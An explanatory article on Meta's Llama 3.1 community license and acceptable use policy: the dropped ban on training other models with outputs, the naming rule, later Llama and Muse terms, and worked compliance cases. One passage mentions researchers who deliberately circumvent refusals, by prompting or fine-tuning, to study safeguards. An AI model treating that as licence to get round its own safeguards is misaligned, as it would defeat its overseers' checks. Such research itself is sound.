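# The Llama 3.1 License and Acceptable Use Policy: Meta's Changes of July 2024

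## Llama's terms before July 2024 and why Meta revised them

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a family of language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, under a revised license. The two previous licenses prohibited developers from using Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. The new license allows this, but developers who distribute the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The accompanying list of forbidden uses stayed almost the same.

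### Open weights under a private contract

Llama is an open-weight model, which means that anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. A closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. A developer who downloads Llama can run it on their own machines, retrain it on private records and keep every prompt to themselves. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page for developers, the company has no access to a downloaded model's inputs or outputs unless the person who downloaded it sends or publishes them.

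Meta's community license sets out what a developer may do with a copy of a Llama model. Meta issues a new license with each version: in July 2023 for Llama 2, in April 2024 for Llama 3 and in July 2024 for Llama 3.1. Meta wrote the license itself, and it is not a standard open-source license. Meta's FAQ describes the terms as "a bespoke commercial license", although its announcements call Llama "open source".

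Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), a person becomes bound by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the Llama Materials, the license's term for the model and its documentation. Meta grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and redistribute these materials, subject to conditions. For example, anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement, and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needs separate permission from Meta.

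One of the conditions, section 1.b.iv, makes Meta's acceptable use policy (AUP) part of the contract. The AUP is a list of forbidden uses on a separate web page, and any use it forbids is a breach of the license. In its FAQ, Meta gives the example of an electricity company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. The company may not do so because the AUP forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Under section 6, Meta may end the agreement if a licensee breaches any term, and the licensee must then stop using the model and delete it. The ban on training with Llama's outputs was directly below the AUP clause and carried the same penalty.

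### Synthetic data, distillation and the 405B model

Suppose a retailer wants a small model that sorts customers' emails into refund requests, repair requests and everything else. Its staff have labelled only two hundred emails, too few to train on, so it prompts a large model to write ten thousand invented, labelled emails. The retailer then trains its small model on this synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated.

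Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. The retailer could distil by running its real emails through the large model and recording the probability of each label, which for one email might be 0.90 for refund, 0.08 for repair and 0.02 for the rest. It then adjusts the small model until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. A common measure of the gap is the sum, over the labels, of *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the small model's; it is zero when the two agree. The label "refund" alone would carry less information, because it doesn't show that the email also looks a little like a repair request. In practice the two techniques overlap, and developers often use "distillation" to mean simply training a small model on a large one's written answers.

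A model with 405 billion parameters suits this work better than everyday use. In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights alone fill about 810 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, the chips Meta used to train the model, has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Meta therefore prepared an 8-bit version, which takes about half the space and fits on one such server. Even so, Meta conceded in its launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), that working with a model of this size is "challenging" for the average developer. The smaller models need far less hardware. In a blog post of the same day, also titled *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the software developer Simon Willison expected the 8B model to run comfortably on consumer hardware, and he had earlier run a 70B model on an Apple machine with 64 gigabytes of memory.

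A teacher model, however, only has to run while it produces the training data. The retailer can rent the 405B model from a cloud provider for as long as it takes to process the ten thousand emails, then use the small model for daily sorting on a cheap machine.

Meta had already worked this way itself, reporting in its launch post that it used the 405B model to improve the post-training of the smaller ones, the stage in which developers tune a model to follow instructions. It also reported that the vast majority of its examples for supervised fine-tuning, one step of that stage, were synthetic. Two days after the launch, in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, Meta's head of product management for generative AI called the 405B "a massive teacher for other models" and credited it with making the 8B and 70B models as good as they were. Willison noted that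 the new small models scored well above their Llama 3 equivalents. But Meta had also improved its training data between the two versions, so the scores cannot show how much of the gain came from the 405B.

### The output-training ban

Section 1.b.v of the Llama 2 license barred licensees from using the Llama Materials, or any "output or results" of them, "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 itself and works derived from it. Meta repeated the clause in the Llama 3 license, replacing "Llama 2" with "Meta Llama 3" in the exemption.

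Under the exemption, a developer could use the largest Llama 2 model to write training data for the smallest, or for a model that someone else had fine-tuned from Llama 2, but could not use that data to train a model from Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Read literally, the exemption covered only the version that the license was for, so developers could not use outputs of Llama 3 to improve Llama 2. It is unclear whether Meta would have objected to that.

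The clause was awkward for AI safety researchers because much of their work uses one model to train or examine another. For example, in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model grades a second model's answers, and the second model is trained using those grades. Researchers studying Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, are likely to need such a setup, as are many who study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. The project broke the license if Llama 2 graded the answers and the second model came from another family.

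Automated interpretability was a less clear case. Researchers use a language model to label the features they detect inside a smaller model. The labels don't improve a model by themselves, but using them to improve a non-Llama model would have violated the ban. The ban also kept researchers from cheaply testing a new technique by fine-tuning a small model on synthetic data to see whether the technique showed any promise before paying for better data.

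Much of the trouble came from the word "improve", which is broader than "train". Someone who used Llama 2 to find faults in another model and then fixed them by hand had arguably improved that model with Llama's outputs. A cautious reader could take the clause to cover almost any project that combined Llama with a second language model.

Meta's FAQ describes the old rule more broadly than the clause itself. There, Meta says that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses restrict the use of the models and their outputs to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise", and it omits the exemption for Llama. The clause mentioned only large language models. If the retailer had trained a simple email classifier that was not a language model, it would have complied with the wording of the license but not with the rule as the FAQ describes it. Licensees accepted the clause, and the Llama 2 license incorporates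 the AUP but not the FAQ, so the narrower wording seems the better guide to what the contract required. The FAQ is still useful evidence of how Meta reads its own terms, which matters to licensees who want to avoid a dispute with Meta.

If Willison is right, the ban stopped less work than its wording suggests. He wrote on the day of the release that using models to improve other models had been a crucial technique for over a year, especially for the community models shared on the site Hugging Face, and that researchers had "mostly been ignoring this restriction". This is one well-placed observer's impression rather than a count, but it is plausible, since Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded model and would normally learn of a breach only from what they publish. Hobbyists had little to fear, but companies and research organisations that Meta might want to sue had good reason to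 obey, and any projects they quietly dropped would not show up on Hugging Face.

### Meta's reasons for lifting the ban

Meta removed the ban in the Llama 3.1 license. The day after the release, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell compared the two licenses line by line in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) and listed the dropped subsection among the main changes.

Meta's launch post mentions the new permission in only one sentence, but the post as a whole makes the motive fairly clear. Meta repeatedly described synthetic data and distillation as purposes of the 405B model, and said no openly available model had offered distillation at this scale before. It announced that partners including Amazon's cloud division, Nvidia and Databricks would support both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper published the same day, reported quality comparable to GPT-4 on many tasks.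 Under the old clause, developers could have downloaded a model of that quality but used it to improve only other Llama models.

Spisak told Sequoia in an interview that the license change "was a big discussion", with "many meetings with Mark" Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He said Meta wanted Llama 3.1 to offer people something new and had listened to what businesses and academic researchers hoped to do. Above all, it wanted "maximal adoption", with the world building on Llama, and for that it had to remove what he called "artificial barriers".

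Meta's commercial reasoning is coherent, since it sells no cloud service and, according to Spisak, its business does not depend on making money directly from Llama. He compared Llama with PyTorch, a machine-learning library that Meta helped build and gave away. Outside researchers published their improvements in PyTorch code, which Meta could use directly in its own systems. Meta therefore gains from wide use of Llama and loses little when somebody trains a small rival model on Llama's outputs. Spisak acknowledged that Meta had discussed competitive concerns about releasing its models openly, but he thought the company was moving fast enough not to worry much. He was a product manager speaking in the week of a launch, so his account is good evidence of the reasons Meta wanted to give, but weaker evidence of what decided those discussions.

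He also said the change addressed a long-standing "pain point" with the terms of closed models. Developers could not train on those models' outputs, he said, or did so with an uneasy conscience, whereas Meta was "encouraging people to do it". The complaint was fair, but Llama's own license had contained a similar restriction until that week.

OpenAI's terms support his account. Under its *Business terms* (2023), customers owned their outputs but could not use them to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. There were exceptions for classifiers and similar tools that customers kept to themselves, and for fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's own models. These terms appear to have still been in force in July 2024. The consumer terms contained a similar ban, which Takizawa (2024) quoted that August in *Are there any restrictions on the handling of output*. OpenAI kept the business ban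 and both exceptions in its services agreement of May 2025, and its *Terms of Use* (2026) still prohibit consumers from using outputs to develop competing models.

Meta's old ban was stricter than OpenAI's in one respect, since it covered every other language model, including a university's experimental one that competed with nobody. OpenAI's ban extends beyond language models but applies only to competitors, and the retailer could have built its email sorter under OpenAI's business terms as long as it kept the tool in-house. Training on a closed model's outputs is still disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

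## What changed in the license and the acceptable use policy

Meta lifted the ban on using Llama's output to train other models by deleting section 1.b.v without replacing it. It also rewrote section 1.b.i, which contains the naming rule and the "Built with Llama" notice, and adjusted a few other passages to match. Otherwise, Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) repeats the Llama 3 license of 18 April 2024 almost word for word. Diffchecker's side-by-side comparison, *3.1 vs 3*, marks 63 removals and 52 additions, but most are changes to product names, web addresses and quotation marks.

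| Subject | Llama 3 license | Llama 3.1 license |
|---|---|---|
| Improving other models with outputs (1.b.v) | Licensees may not improve any other large language model, except Llama 3 and its derivatives | No such clause |
| What triggers the naming rule (1.b.i) | Using the Llama Materials to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve an AI model that the licensee distributes | Using the Llama Materials "or any outputs or results" of them in the same ways |
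| Start of the model's name (1.b.i) | "Llama 3" | "Llama" |
| Notice to display (1.b.i) | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" |
| What triggers the notice (1.b.i) | Distributing the Llama Materials, or a product or service that "uses" them | Distributing the Llama Materials, or a product or service that "contains" them |
| Text of the "Notice" file (1.b.iii) | Names Meta Llama 3 and its license | Names Llama 3.1 and its license |
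| Acceptable use policy (1.b.iv) | Llama 3 policy | Llama 3.1 policy |
| Trademark that licensees may use (5.a) | "Llama 3" | "Llama" |

### Permission by deletion

Section 1.a, which grants licensees rights to the Llama Materials, is the same in both licenses. Meta did not add outputs to this grant. Developers may train other models on Llama 3.1's outputs because the contract no longer forbids it, but no clause expressly gives them the right.

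The license does not expressly permit training other models on Llama's outputs, as a cautious lawyer might have preferred, but there is little doubt that Meta meant to allow it. The naming rule sets a condition for distributing models trained on outputs, which would be pointless if Meta still forbade the training. On the Hugging Face model card for *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta lists synthetic data generation and distillation among the intended uses and adds that the license "allows for these use cases". In the announcement that Willison quoted on launch day, Meta said developers could now use outputs to improve other models "for the first time", which slightly overstates the change, given the old exemption for Llama 3 models.

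Meta did not settle who owns Llama's outputs. Under section 5.b, licensees own the modifications and derivative works they make from the Llama Materials, but a model trained only on Llama's outputs may be neither. In its FAQ, Meta distinguishes such a model from a derivative work because the model "may not be based on or incorporate Llama".

The deletion also does not apply to the outputs of earlier models. Each license covers only the version it names, so the ban still binds anyone who uses Llama 3 today, as Meta confirms in its FAQ. A developer with old synthetic data from Llama therefore needs to know which version generated it.

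### The wider naming rule

The naming rule in the Llama 3 license mentioned only the Llama Materials. It typically applied to developers who fine-tuned Llama 3 and published the result. In the Llama 3.1 license, Meta added outputs to the rule, replacing the ban on using Llama to improve other language models with a requirement to label those models.

For models that are not language models, the new license may be stricter than the old one. The old ban did not cover the retailer's simple email classifier, and the old naming rule did not mention outputs, so the retailer could arguably have published the classifier under any name. If the training data comes from Llama 3.1, the name must start with "Llama". But the old rule on using the Llama Materials to train a model could also be read to include generating training data with Llama 3, in which case Meta only spelled out an existing duty.

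The Llama 3.1 license shortened the prefix required in the names of fine-tuned models from "Llama 3" to "Llama", so a name no longer has to reveal the version. Meta changed the trademark clause to match. Section 5.a prohibits most uses of Meta's names and marks, with an exception for uses that the naming rule requires. That exception now covers "Llama" instead of "Llama 3". Any goodwill the name earns belongs to Meta, so a developer who builds a successful model on Llama's outputs also promotes Meta's brand.

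Meta dropped its own name from "Meta Llama" throughout the license. Mitchell speculated that Meta may have wanted to distance itself slightly from the project, so that the branding would suggest a community more than a vendor. Meta kept control of the license and the trademark.

### From "uses" to "contains"

Both licenses require a distributor to pass on a copy of the agreement and to display the notice prominently on a related website, user interface, blog post, "about" page or product documentation. The Llama 3 license applied these duties to any product or service that "uses" the Llama Materials, including another AI model. Meta changed "uses" to "contains" in the Llama 3.1 license. Mitchell listed this change among his main takeaways, writing that Meta had "tightened up the language" about when developers must badge or brand their projects.

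The change from "uses" to "contains" matters most for models trained on Llama's outputs. Such a model arguably uses Llama, which generated its training data, but it contains none of Llama's weights. Under the old wording, a developer might have had to put "Llama" in the model's name and include the notice. According to the FAQ, a model trained on a synthetic dataset from Llama needs the name but not the notice.

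The word "contains" is less clear for online services. A website that sends its visitors' questions to a Llama model on another company's servers uses Llama, but it is debatable whether the website contains it. In its FAQ, Meta applies the notice to any product or service that incorporates Llama or is "built on" it, which seems broader than the license.

### The clauses Meta kept

Meta kept the limit of 700 million monthly active users and the way it is measured. A company counts the users of its own and its affiliates' products in the calendar month before the version's release, which was March 2024 for Llama 3 and June 2024 for Llama 3.1. A company above the limit in that month has no rights under the license unless Meta grants them at its sole discretion. A company that grows past the limit later can keep using Llama 3.1, although it may need permission for the next version. The limit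 does not apply to someone who receives Llama as part of another licensee's finished product.

The litigation clause, 5.c, is unchanged apart from the product name. Licensees lose their licenses if they sue Meta or anyone else on the ground that the Llama Materials or Llama's outputs infringe their intellectual property. The licenses end on the day the licensee files the claim, whatever the court later decides. The clause also requires each licensee to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims arising from the licensee's use or distribution of the Llama Materials.

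Meta still provides the model and its outputs "as is", without warranties, and excludes liability for lost profits and indirect damages. California law governs the agreement and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction, even for licensees in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, whose contract is with Meta's Irish subsidiary.

### The acceptable use policy

Meta issued a separate acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1 but did not add, remove or reword any prohibitions. The comparison in Diffchecker's *llama 3.1 AUP* shows only a new product name, a new web address for the policy and a new link for reporting problems with the model. In the copy on the Hugging Face page for the 8B model, the last line, on reporting unlicensed uses, still gives the name as "Meta Llama 3", evidently because someone at Meta edited the old policy and missed that line.

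Licensees may not use Llama 3.1, or allow others to use it, to do any of the following:

1. **Break the law or violate other people's rights.** This group includes terrorism, child exploitation, human trafficking, harassment, unlawful discrimination in jobs, credit or housing, practising a profession such as law or medicine without authorisation, handling sensitive personal data without the legally required consent, infringing third parties' rights, and writing malware.
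2. **Engage in activities that risk death or bodily harm.** Meta lists military and nuclear applications, warfare, espionage, work subject to US arms-export rules, guns and illegal weapons, illegal drugs, self-harm, incitement to violence, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery.
3. **Intentionally deceive others.** Examples are fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews, impersonation, and presenting Llama's outputs as the work of a human.
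4. **Hide known dangers.** Licensees must tell end users about any known dangers of their AI systems.

The second group is harder to apply than the others because many of its items are ordinary lines of work. It opens with activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm" and then lists examples. The wording leaves unclear whether every military use counts or only dangerous ones. For example, an army clerk who summarises canteen invoices with Llama puts nobody in danger, but the use is still related to the military.

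Meta's FAQ defines critical infrastructure as infrastructure that governments consider essential to society and the economy, such as highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. Even a company registered as an infrastructure operator under German law may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the infrastructure. The electricity company in Meta's example could therefore presumably use it to draft job advertisements. Researchers, government agencies and others can ask Meta to allow a use that the AUP forbids, and Meta considers these requests case by case.

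The new license lets people train other models on Llama's outputs, but Meta did not add a rule specifically for those models to the AUP. The policy restricts what people do with Llama 3.1, so using the model to generate training data for a forbidden purpose, such as a model that writes malware, would presumably still be forbidden.

The AUP also directs licensees to a web page for its "most recent copy", but neither the AUP nor the license makes clear whether Meta could tighten the rules for people who have already accepted them. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* now on Meta's site has updated links but the same prohibitions as in 2024.

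### Llama 3.2 and Llama 4

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), dated 25 September, and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), dated 5 April, kept Llama 3.1's naming rule and notice in the same words. Neither license restored the ban on using Llama's output to train other models. Both kept the litigation clause and the limit of 700 million users, counted anew at each release.

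The AUP changed more with Llama 3.2 than it had with Llama 3.1. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy* contains two new prohibitions:

- Licensees may not intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures, or enable functions that Meta has disabled.
- They may not interact with third-party tools or models designed for unlawful content or harmful conduct, or present the outputs of such tools as associated with Meta or Llama.

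Meta also added US laws on biological and chemical weapons to the military item. It reworded the item on personal data, which now mentions information about a person's identity as well as health and demographic details.

The newer policy's prohibition on circumventing safety measures could affect AI safety researchers, because it has no exception for research. Some of them deliberately circumvent these measures to study how easily a user can talk a model out of its refusals, or how little fine-tuning it takes to remove those refusals. Llama 3.1's AUP has no equivalent prohibition, so a researcher who wants to do this work without asking Meta for permission may be safer using the older model.

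From Llama 3.2 on, Meta also withheld its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta put this restriction in the AUP, although it limits the rights granted in the license. According to the FAQ, a US company may have developers in an EU office work with the models and may sell the resulting product in the EU. Europeans may use that product, but a French company may not build it. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* retains this restriction and all the additions from Llama 3.2.

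### The Muse models

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which, unlike Llama, was not available for download. At first it was mainly an in-house tool (Fortune, 2026), and only selected partners had access through a programming interface (API). On 8 July the company opened a public preview of the API to developers in the United States, according to Meta's developer blog (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026).

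The API terms replaced those of Meta's earlier Llama API. *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), a record from the contract-tracking service ConductAtlas, shows that Meta removed the 700 million user limit and the EU restriction on multimodal models from the API terms. Both still apply to people who download Llama models under licenses that contain them.

The API terms also restrict training on outputs. Under the July 2026 text recorded by ConductAtlas, customers own their outputs but may not use them to train, fine-tune, distill or otherwise improve an AI model "that competes with Meta's models or services" unless Meta agrees in writing. They also may not systematically collect outputs as training data for competing models. In August, Meta extended the clause to other competing products and services. The terms allow using outputs solely to evaluate or benchmark one's own systems. Meta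 has revised the terms several times since, most recently in a version dated 9 October. ConductAtlas' *Meta may use Content to provide Services* mentions no change to this clause in its summaries of the September and 2 October revisions.

This rule resembles the one in OpenAI's terms. Both differ from Meta's old ban on training other models on Llama's outputs in that they extend beyond language models but apply only to competitors. Meta has less commercial reason to be permissive with Muse Spark than it had with Llama 3.1, because it now charges developers for access to its models and could lose paying customers to a cheaper imitation.

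Meta chose much looser terms for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that people can run on their own machines. Hugging Face (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had distilled it from Muse and released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) confirms this. Apache 2.0 has no naming rule, user limit, list of forbidden uses or restriction on outputs. Developers can therefore use Glimmer to generate synthetic data from a Meta model without having to put "Llama" in a product's name.

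Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the license "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reported that Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, described it as a true open-source license without commercial restrictions. Brock added that the model itself was not fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data and code.

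Meta has kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. But it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark on 15 October 2026 (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*). Developers can download them from Hugging Face and three cloud platforms (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). The training restriction in the API terms covers outputs that customers obtain through the API, so it does not by itself determine how people may use outputs from a downloaded copy.

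## Working out which duties apply to a project

To work out their duties to Meta, a developer who has used Llama needs to know which version they used, whether the project contains Llama's weights or only uses its outputs, whether the result is an AI model, and whether they will release it. The version comes first because the Llama 3 license prohibits some projects that the Llama 3.1 license allows.

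### The four questions

1. Which version of Llama produced the material? With Llama 2 or Llama 3, the output-training ban still applies. A developer who wants to train an unrelated language model has to generate the data again with a newer version. With Llama 3.1 or later, they can go on to the next question.
2. Does the project contain Llama's weights? If so, a developer who releases it must provide a copy of the license and display the "Built with Llama" notice. Any copies of the model they hand out must also include a text file called "Notice", with a sentence naming the license and Meta's copyright. A project that used only Llama's outputs has none of these duties.
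3. Is the result an AI model? If Llama or its outputs helped to create or improve the model, its name must start with "Llama". The license doesn't define "AI model", but a simple email classifier presumably counts. A website or a novel does not.
4. Will the developer distribute the result or make it available? If not, they owe no copy, notice, file or name.

The Acceptable Use Policy applies to every project from the first prompt. It also forbids licensees to "allow others" to use Llama 3.1 for a banned purpose. Companies with more than 700 million users need Meta's permission before they use Llama 3.1 at all.

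For Llama 3.1, the duties on release are as follows:

| What the developer releases | License copy | "Built with Llama" | Notice file | Name starts with "Llama" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged copy of the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No new name needed |
| A fine-tuned version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An app with the model inside it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| An online service that runs the model on the developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
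| An unrelated model trained on outputs | No | No | No | Yes |
| A text, website or dataset written with the model | No | No | No | No |

Two rows involve some interpretation. The license requires the "Built with Llama" notice even for an unchanged copy, but Meta's FAQ mentions it only for products and services built on Llama. The FAQ also calls for online services to provide the license or a link to it, even though they don't give users any Llama Materials for a copy to accompany.

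### Publishing a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B

Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B on Icelandic text and publishes the result on Hugging Face. Icelandic isn't one of the eight languages that the model officially supports, but Meta allows fine-tuning for other languages if the developer follows the license and the AUP. The published model contains Llama's weights in altered form, it is an AI model, and anyone can download it, so every duty applies:

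- The developer adds a copy of the Llama 3.1 license to the repository.
- They write "Built with Llama" near the top of the model's page or in a related blog post. In its FAQ, Meta accepts the title, subtitle or first few sentences of a post, but not a footnote or the last page of a four-page article.
- They add the Notice file. AMD's *Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct-FP8-KV*, a compressed version of the largest model, has one that is 116 bytes long and contains only the required sentence.
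- They choose a name such as "Llama Icelandic 8B". "Icelandic Llama 8B" would break the rule.
- They follow the AUP in their own work and do not let others use the model for purposes it forbids.

The Notice file requirement is the least certain of these duties. Section 1.b.iii requires the file in "copies of the Llama Materials", and someone could argue that a fine-tuned model is a derivative work rather than a copy. But the license's definition of the Llama Materials includes "any portion" of them, and adding the file takes a minute.

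Software companies have the same duties when they ship Llama inside a product. CrowdStrike's *Legal Notices*, part of the security company's product documentation, includes "Built with Llama", the copyright sentence and the full license on one page. The license allows the notice to appear in product documentation. Still, a page of legal notices seems closer to Meta's footnote example than to its blog post, and a cautious company would also mention Llama where customers are likely to look.

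### Training an unrelated model on 100,000 answers

A second developer prompts the 405B model for 100,000 answers, uses them to train a 7B model from Mistral, and publishes the trained model. The license version is again 3.1, and the developer is distributing an AI model, but that model contains none of Llama's weights.

Meta's FAQ gives an almost identical example, in which a developer generates a synthetic dataset with the 405B model, trains their own model on it and releases that model as "Llama Xxxx". The developer doesn't need to include the "Built with Llama" notice, the license copy or the Notice file, because these accompany Llama Materials and the release contains none. Mistral's license still covers Mistral's weights.

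The developer therefore has only one duty on release, which is to start the model's name with "Llama", Meta's trademark, even though the model consists entirely of Mistral's weights. By contrast, a phone app that runs Llama itself can have any name and put a line of credit on its "about" page.

Section 1.b.i applies to "any outputs or results" and sets no minimum, so a developer who used a hundred answers among a million human-written ones would have the same duty. The AUP also applied while the developer was generating the answers.

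If the developer had used Llama 3 70B instead, they would have broken the ban on using its outputs to train other models, whatever they named their model.

### Cases that are harder to classify

**Models kept in-house.** A company that fine-tunes Llama 3.1 for its own staff distributes nothing, so it can call the model whatever it likes. Academic researchers often don't distribute a model either. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy, ran Llama 3.1 8B locally and altered its activations as it ran. The researchers released no weights or fine-tuned versions, and wrote that they believed the license permitted this use. The license's wording supports them, since publishing findings about a model does not make the model available.

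The limits of "in-house" use are less clear. The naming rule covers models that a developer has "made available" as well as those it has distributed, so it probably applies when customers chat with a company's model through its website, even though they never receive a copy. The license does not specify whether sharing a model with a subsidiary or a contractor also counts.

**Llama as a grader or filter.** Sometimes Llama writes none of the training data and only helps to choose it. *SmolLM2* (2025), by Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues at Hugging Face, describes a mathematics dataset built this way for a small language model. The team had Llama 3.1 70B score web pages for mathematical content and step-by-step reasoning, trained a classifier on the scores, and used the classifier to select pages from billions of candidates. They then trained the language model on the selected pages, but not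 on Llama's scores.

The classifier's developers trained it on Llama's outputs, so its name must start with "Llama" if they release it. Whether the rule also applies to the language model is a matter of interpretation, but the literal wording favours applying it. The rule covers using outputs to "otherwise improve" a model and makes no exception for indirect help. There is also evidence that the classifier helps. When Ben Allal and colleagues applied it to an existing mathematics dataset, models trained on the pages it rated highest did better than models trained on the original dataset. One could still argue that Llama improved the dataset rather than the model, and Meta's only example in the FAQ is a dataset that Llama wrote.

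The case for applying the rule is stronger for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because Llama's grades are the training signal. It is weaker if Llama is used only to mark a finished model's answers, since measuring a model doesn't improve it.

A developer who is unsure whether the naming rule applies might add "Llama" to the model's name as a precaution. The license doesn't quite allow this, because it permits use of the trademark "solely as required" by that rule, but Meta seems unlikely to object.

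**Apps that call a hosted Llama.** Many developers send prompts to a cloud provider that runs the model instead of downloading it. The host clearly makes Llama available, so it has to give credit. NVIDIA's page for its hosted version, *llama-3.1-405b-instruct*, lists the Llama license and the words "Built with Llama".

Whether the app's developer must do the same depends on whether one follows the license ("contains") or the broader FAQ ("built on or incorporates"). An app that only exchanges text with a server contains no Llama Materials. But in one of the FAQ's examples, a developer adds AI features "built using Llama 3.2" to an existing service and displays the notice. Meta doesn't mention who runs the model in that example. Displaying the notice takes little effort and would satisfy both texts. Developers should also read the host's contract, since Meta warns that hosting providers may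 add terms.

**Datasets generated by others.** The Magpie Align project publishes a million synthetic conversations generated with Llama 3.1 70B and another million generated with Llama 3 70B. A third party could download one of these datasets and train a model on it without ever having used Llama.

The license mentions outputs separately from the Llama Materials, so someone who has only downloaded a dataset of Llama outputs has arguably never accepted Meta's terms and has no duty under the naming rule. The dataset's publisher may have attached its own conditions, but Meta's license does not expressly require publishers to pass on the naming rule. This conclusion is an interpretation, because Meta's FAQ doesn't address the situation.

 

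The situation is different for anyone who has accepted the Llama 3.1 license for some other reason. The naming rule covers "any outputs or results" of Llama, not just those the licensee generated. So a laboratory that once downloaded Llama 3.1 for a test and now trains on the Llama 3.1 conversations is probably bound by the rule. If it also accepted the Llama 3 license, training on the older conversations may breach that license's ban on training with outputs.

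Developers can check this for Magpie Align's datasets because the project lists the model used to generate each one. Origins are often harder to trace. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licenses in AI supply chains, found that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets. It advises developers to look up the licenses of the datasets a model declares and to treat missing information as a risk.

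A model can also inherit duties from several companies at once. The Japanese team behind Llama 3.1 Swallow first told users that they had to comply only with Meta's license. But the team had tuned the 8B and 70B Instruct models on synthetic data from Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. In Swallow LLM's *Regarding the License and Terms of Use Amendment for Llama 3.1 Swallow*, the team apologised for the oversight and said it had concluded that Google's terms class both models as "Model Derivatives" of Gemma, so users must also follow Google's use restrictions. The base models, which the team had built without Gemma data, kept their original terms.

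Under Google's terms, as the team read them, restrictions on use also apply to a new model trained on the outputs, whereas Meta requires only that the new model's name start with "Llama". When a project draws on two model families, the developer has to meet both sets of terms. For example, putting "Llama" at the start of a model's name would not excuse a developer who had also trained it on outputs from OpenAI in breach of OpenAI's ban on competing models.

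### The complaint about a single token

On Meta's Hugging Face page, a user complained that the license would brand any work Llama had touched. Araki, in *llama3.1 license restrictions*, argued that if a work contains "even a single token" from Llama, its maker must state that it was built with Llama. A token is a word or a piece of one. Araki gave three kinds of example:

- A developer uses Llama to edit or enrich some training data, and then has to name the resulting model after Llama.
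- A developer fine-tunes Llama to correct grammar and runs a dataset through it. Any model trained on the corrected text becomes a Llama model.
- Someone asks Llama for a YouTube video description, a fix to a website's styling or a shorter paragraph of documentation, and the whole video, website or document counts as "built with Llama".

Araki is largely right about the first two. The naming rule has no minimum amount and no exception for light editing, so a developer who releases such a model has to use the prefix. They would not also have to display the notice, because the model contains no Llama Materials.

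The third example is wrong. Araki, who disclaimed any legal expertise, suspected it might be. The example depends on treating outputs as Llama Materials, but the phrase "the Llama Materials or any outputs or results of the Llama Materials" would make little sense if outputs were already included. The naming rule doesn't apply either, since a video is not an AI model. Under Meta's FAQ, even a model trained on a whole synthetic dataset needs no "Built with Llama" notice, so a video with one generated description can hardly need one. The AUP does forbid the video's maker from passing the description off as human writing, but complying with that doesn't require crediting Llama.

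Araki would have preferred Apache 2.0, under which developers who redistribute a fine-tuned model must keep existing attribution notices but can choose its name.

### Three released models

Reflection 70B, which the developer Matt Shumer released in September 2024, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on synthetic data. Its model card calls it *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*. This breaks the license's naming rule because the name includes "Llama" but does not start with it, whereas "Llama-3.1 Reflection 70B" would have complied. The name still shows users where the model came from, which is presumably the purpose of the rule.

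DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a fine-tuned Llama, though the word "distill" in its name makes this easy to miss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its own R1 model as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student, so the result contains Llama's weights. The full set of duties therefore applies, and the model's name should start with "Llama" rather than "DeepSeek".

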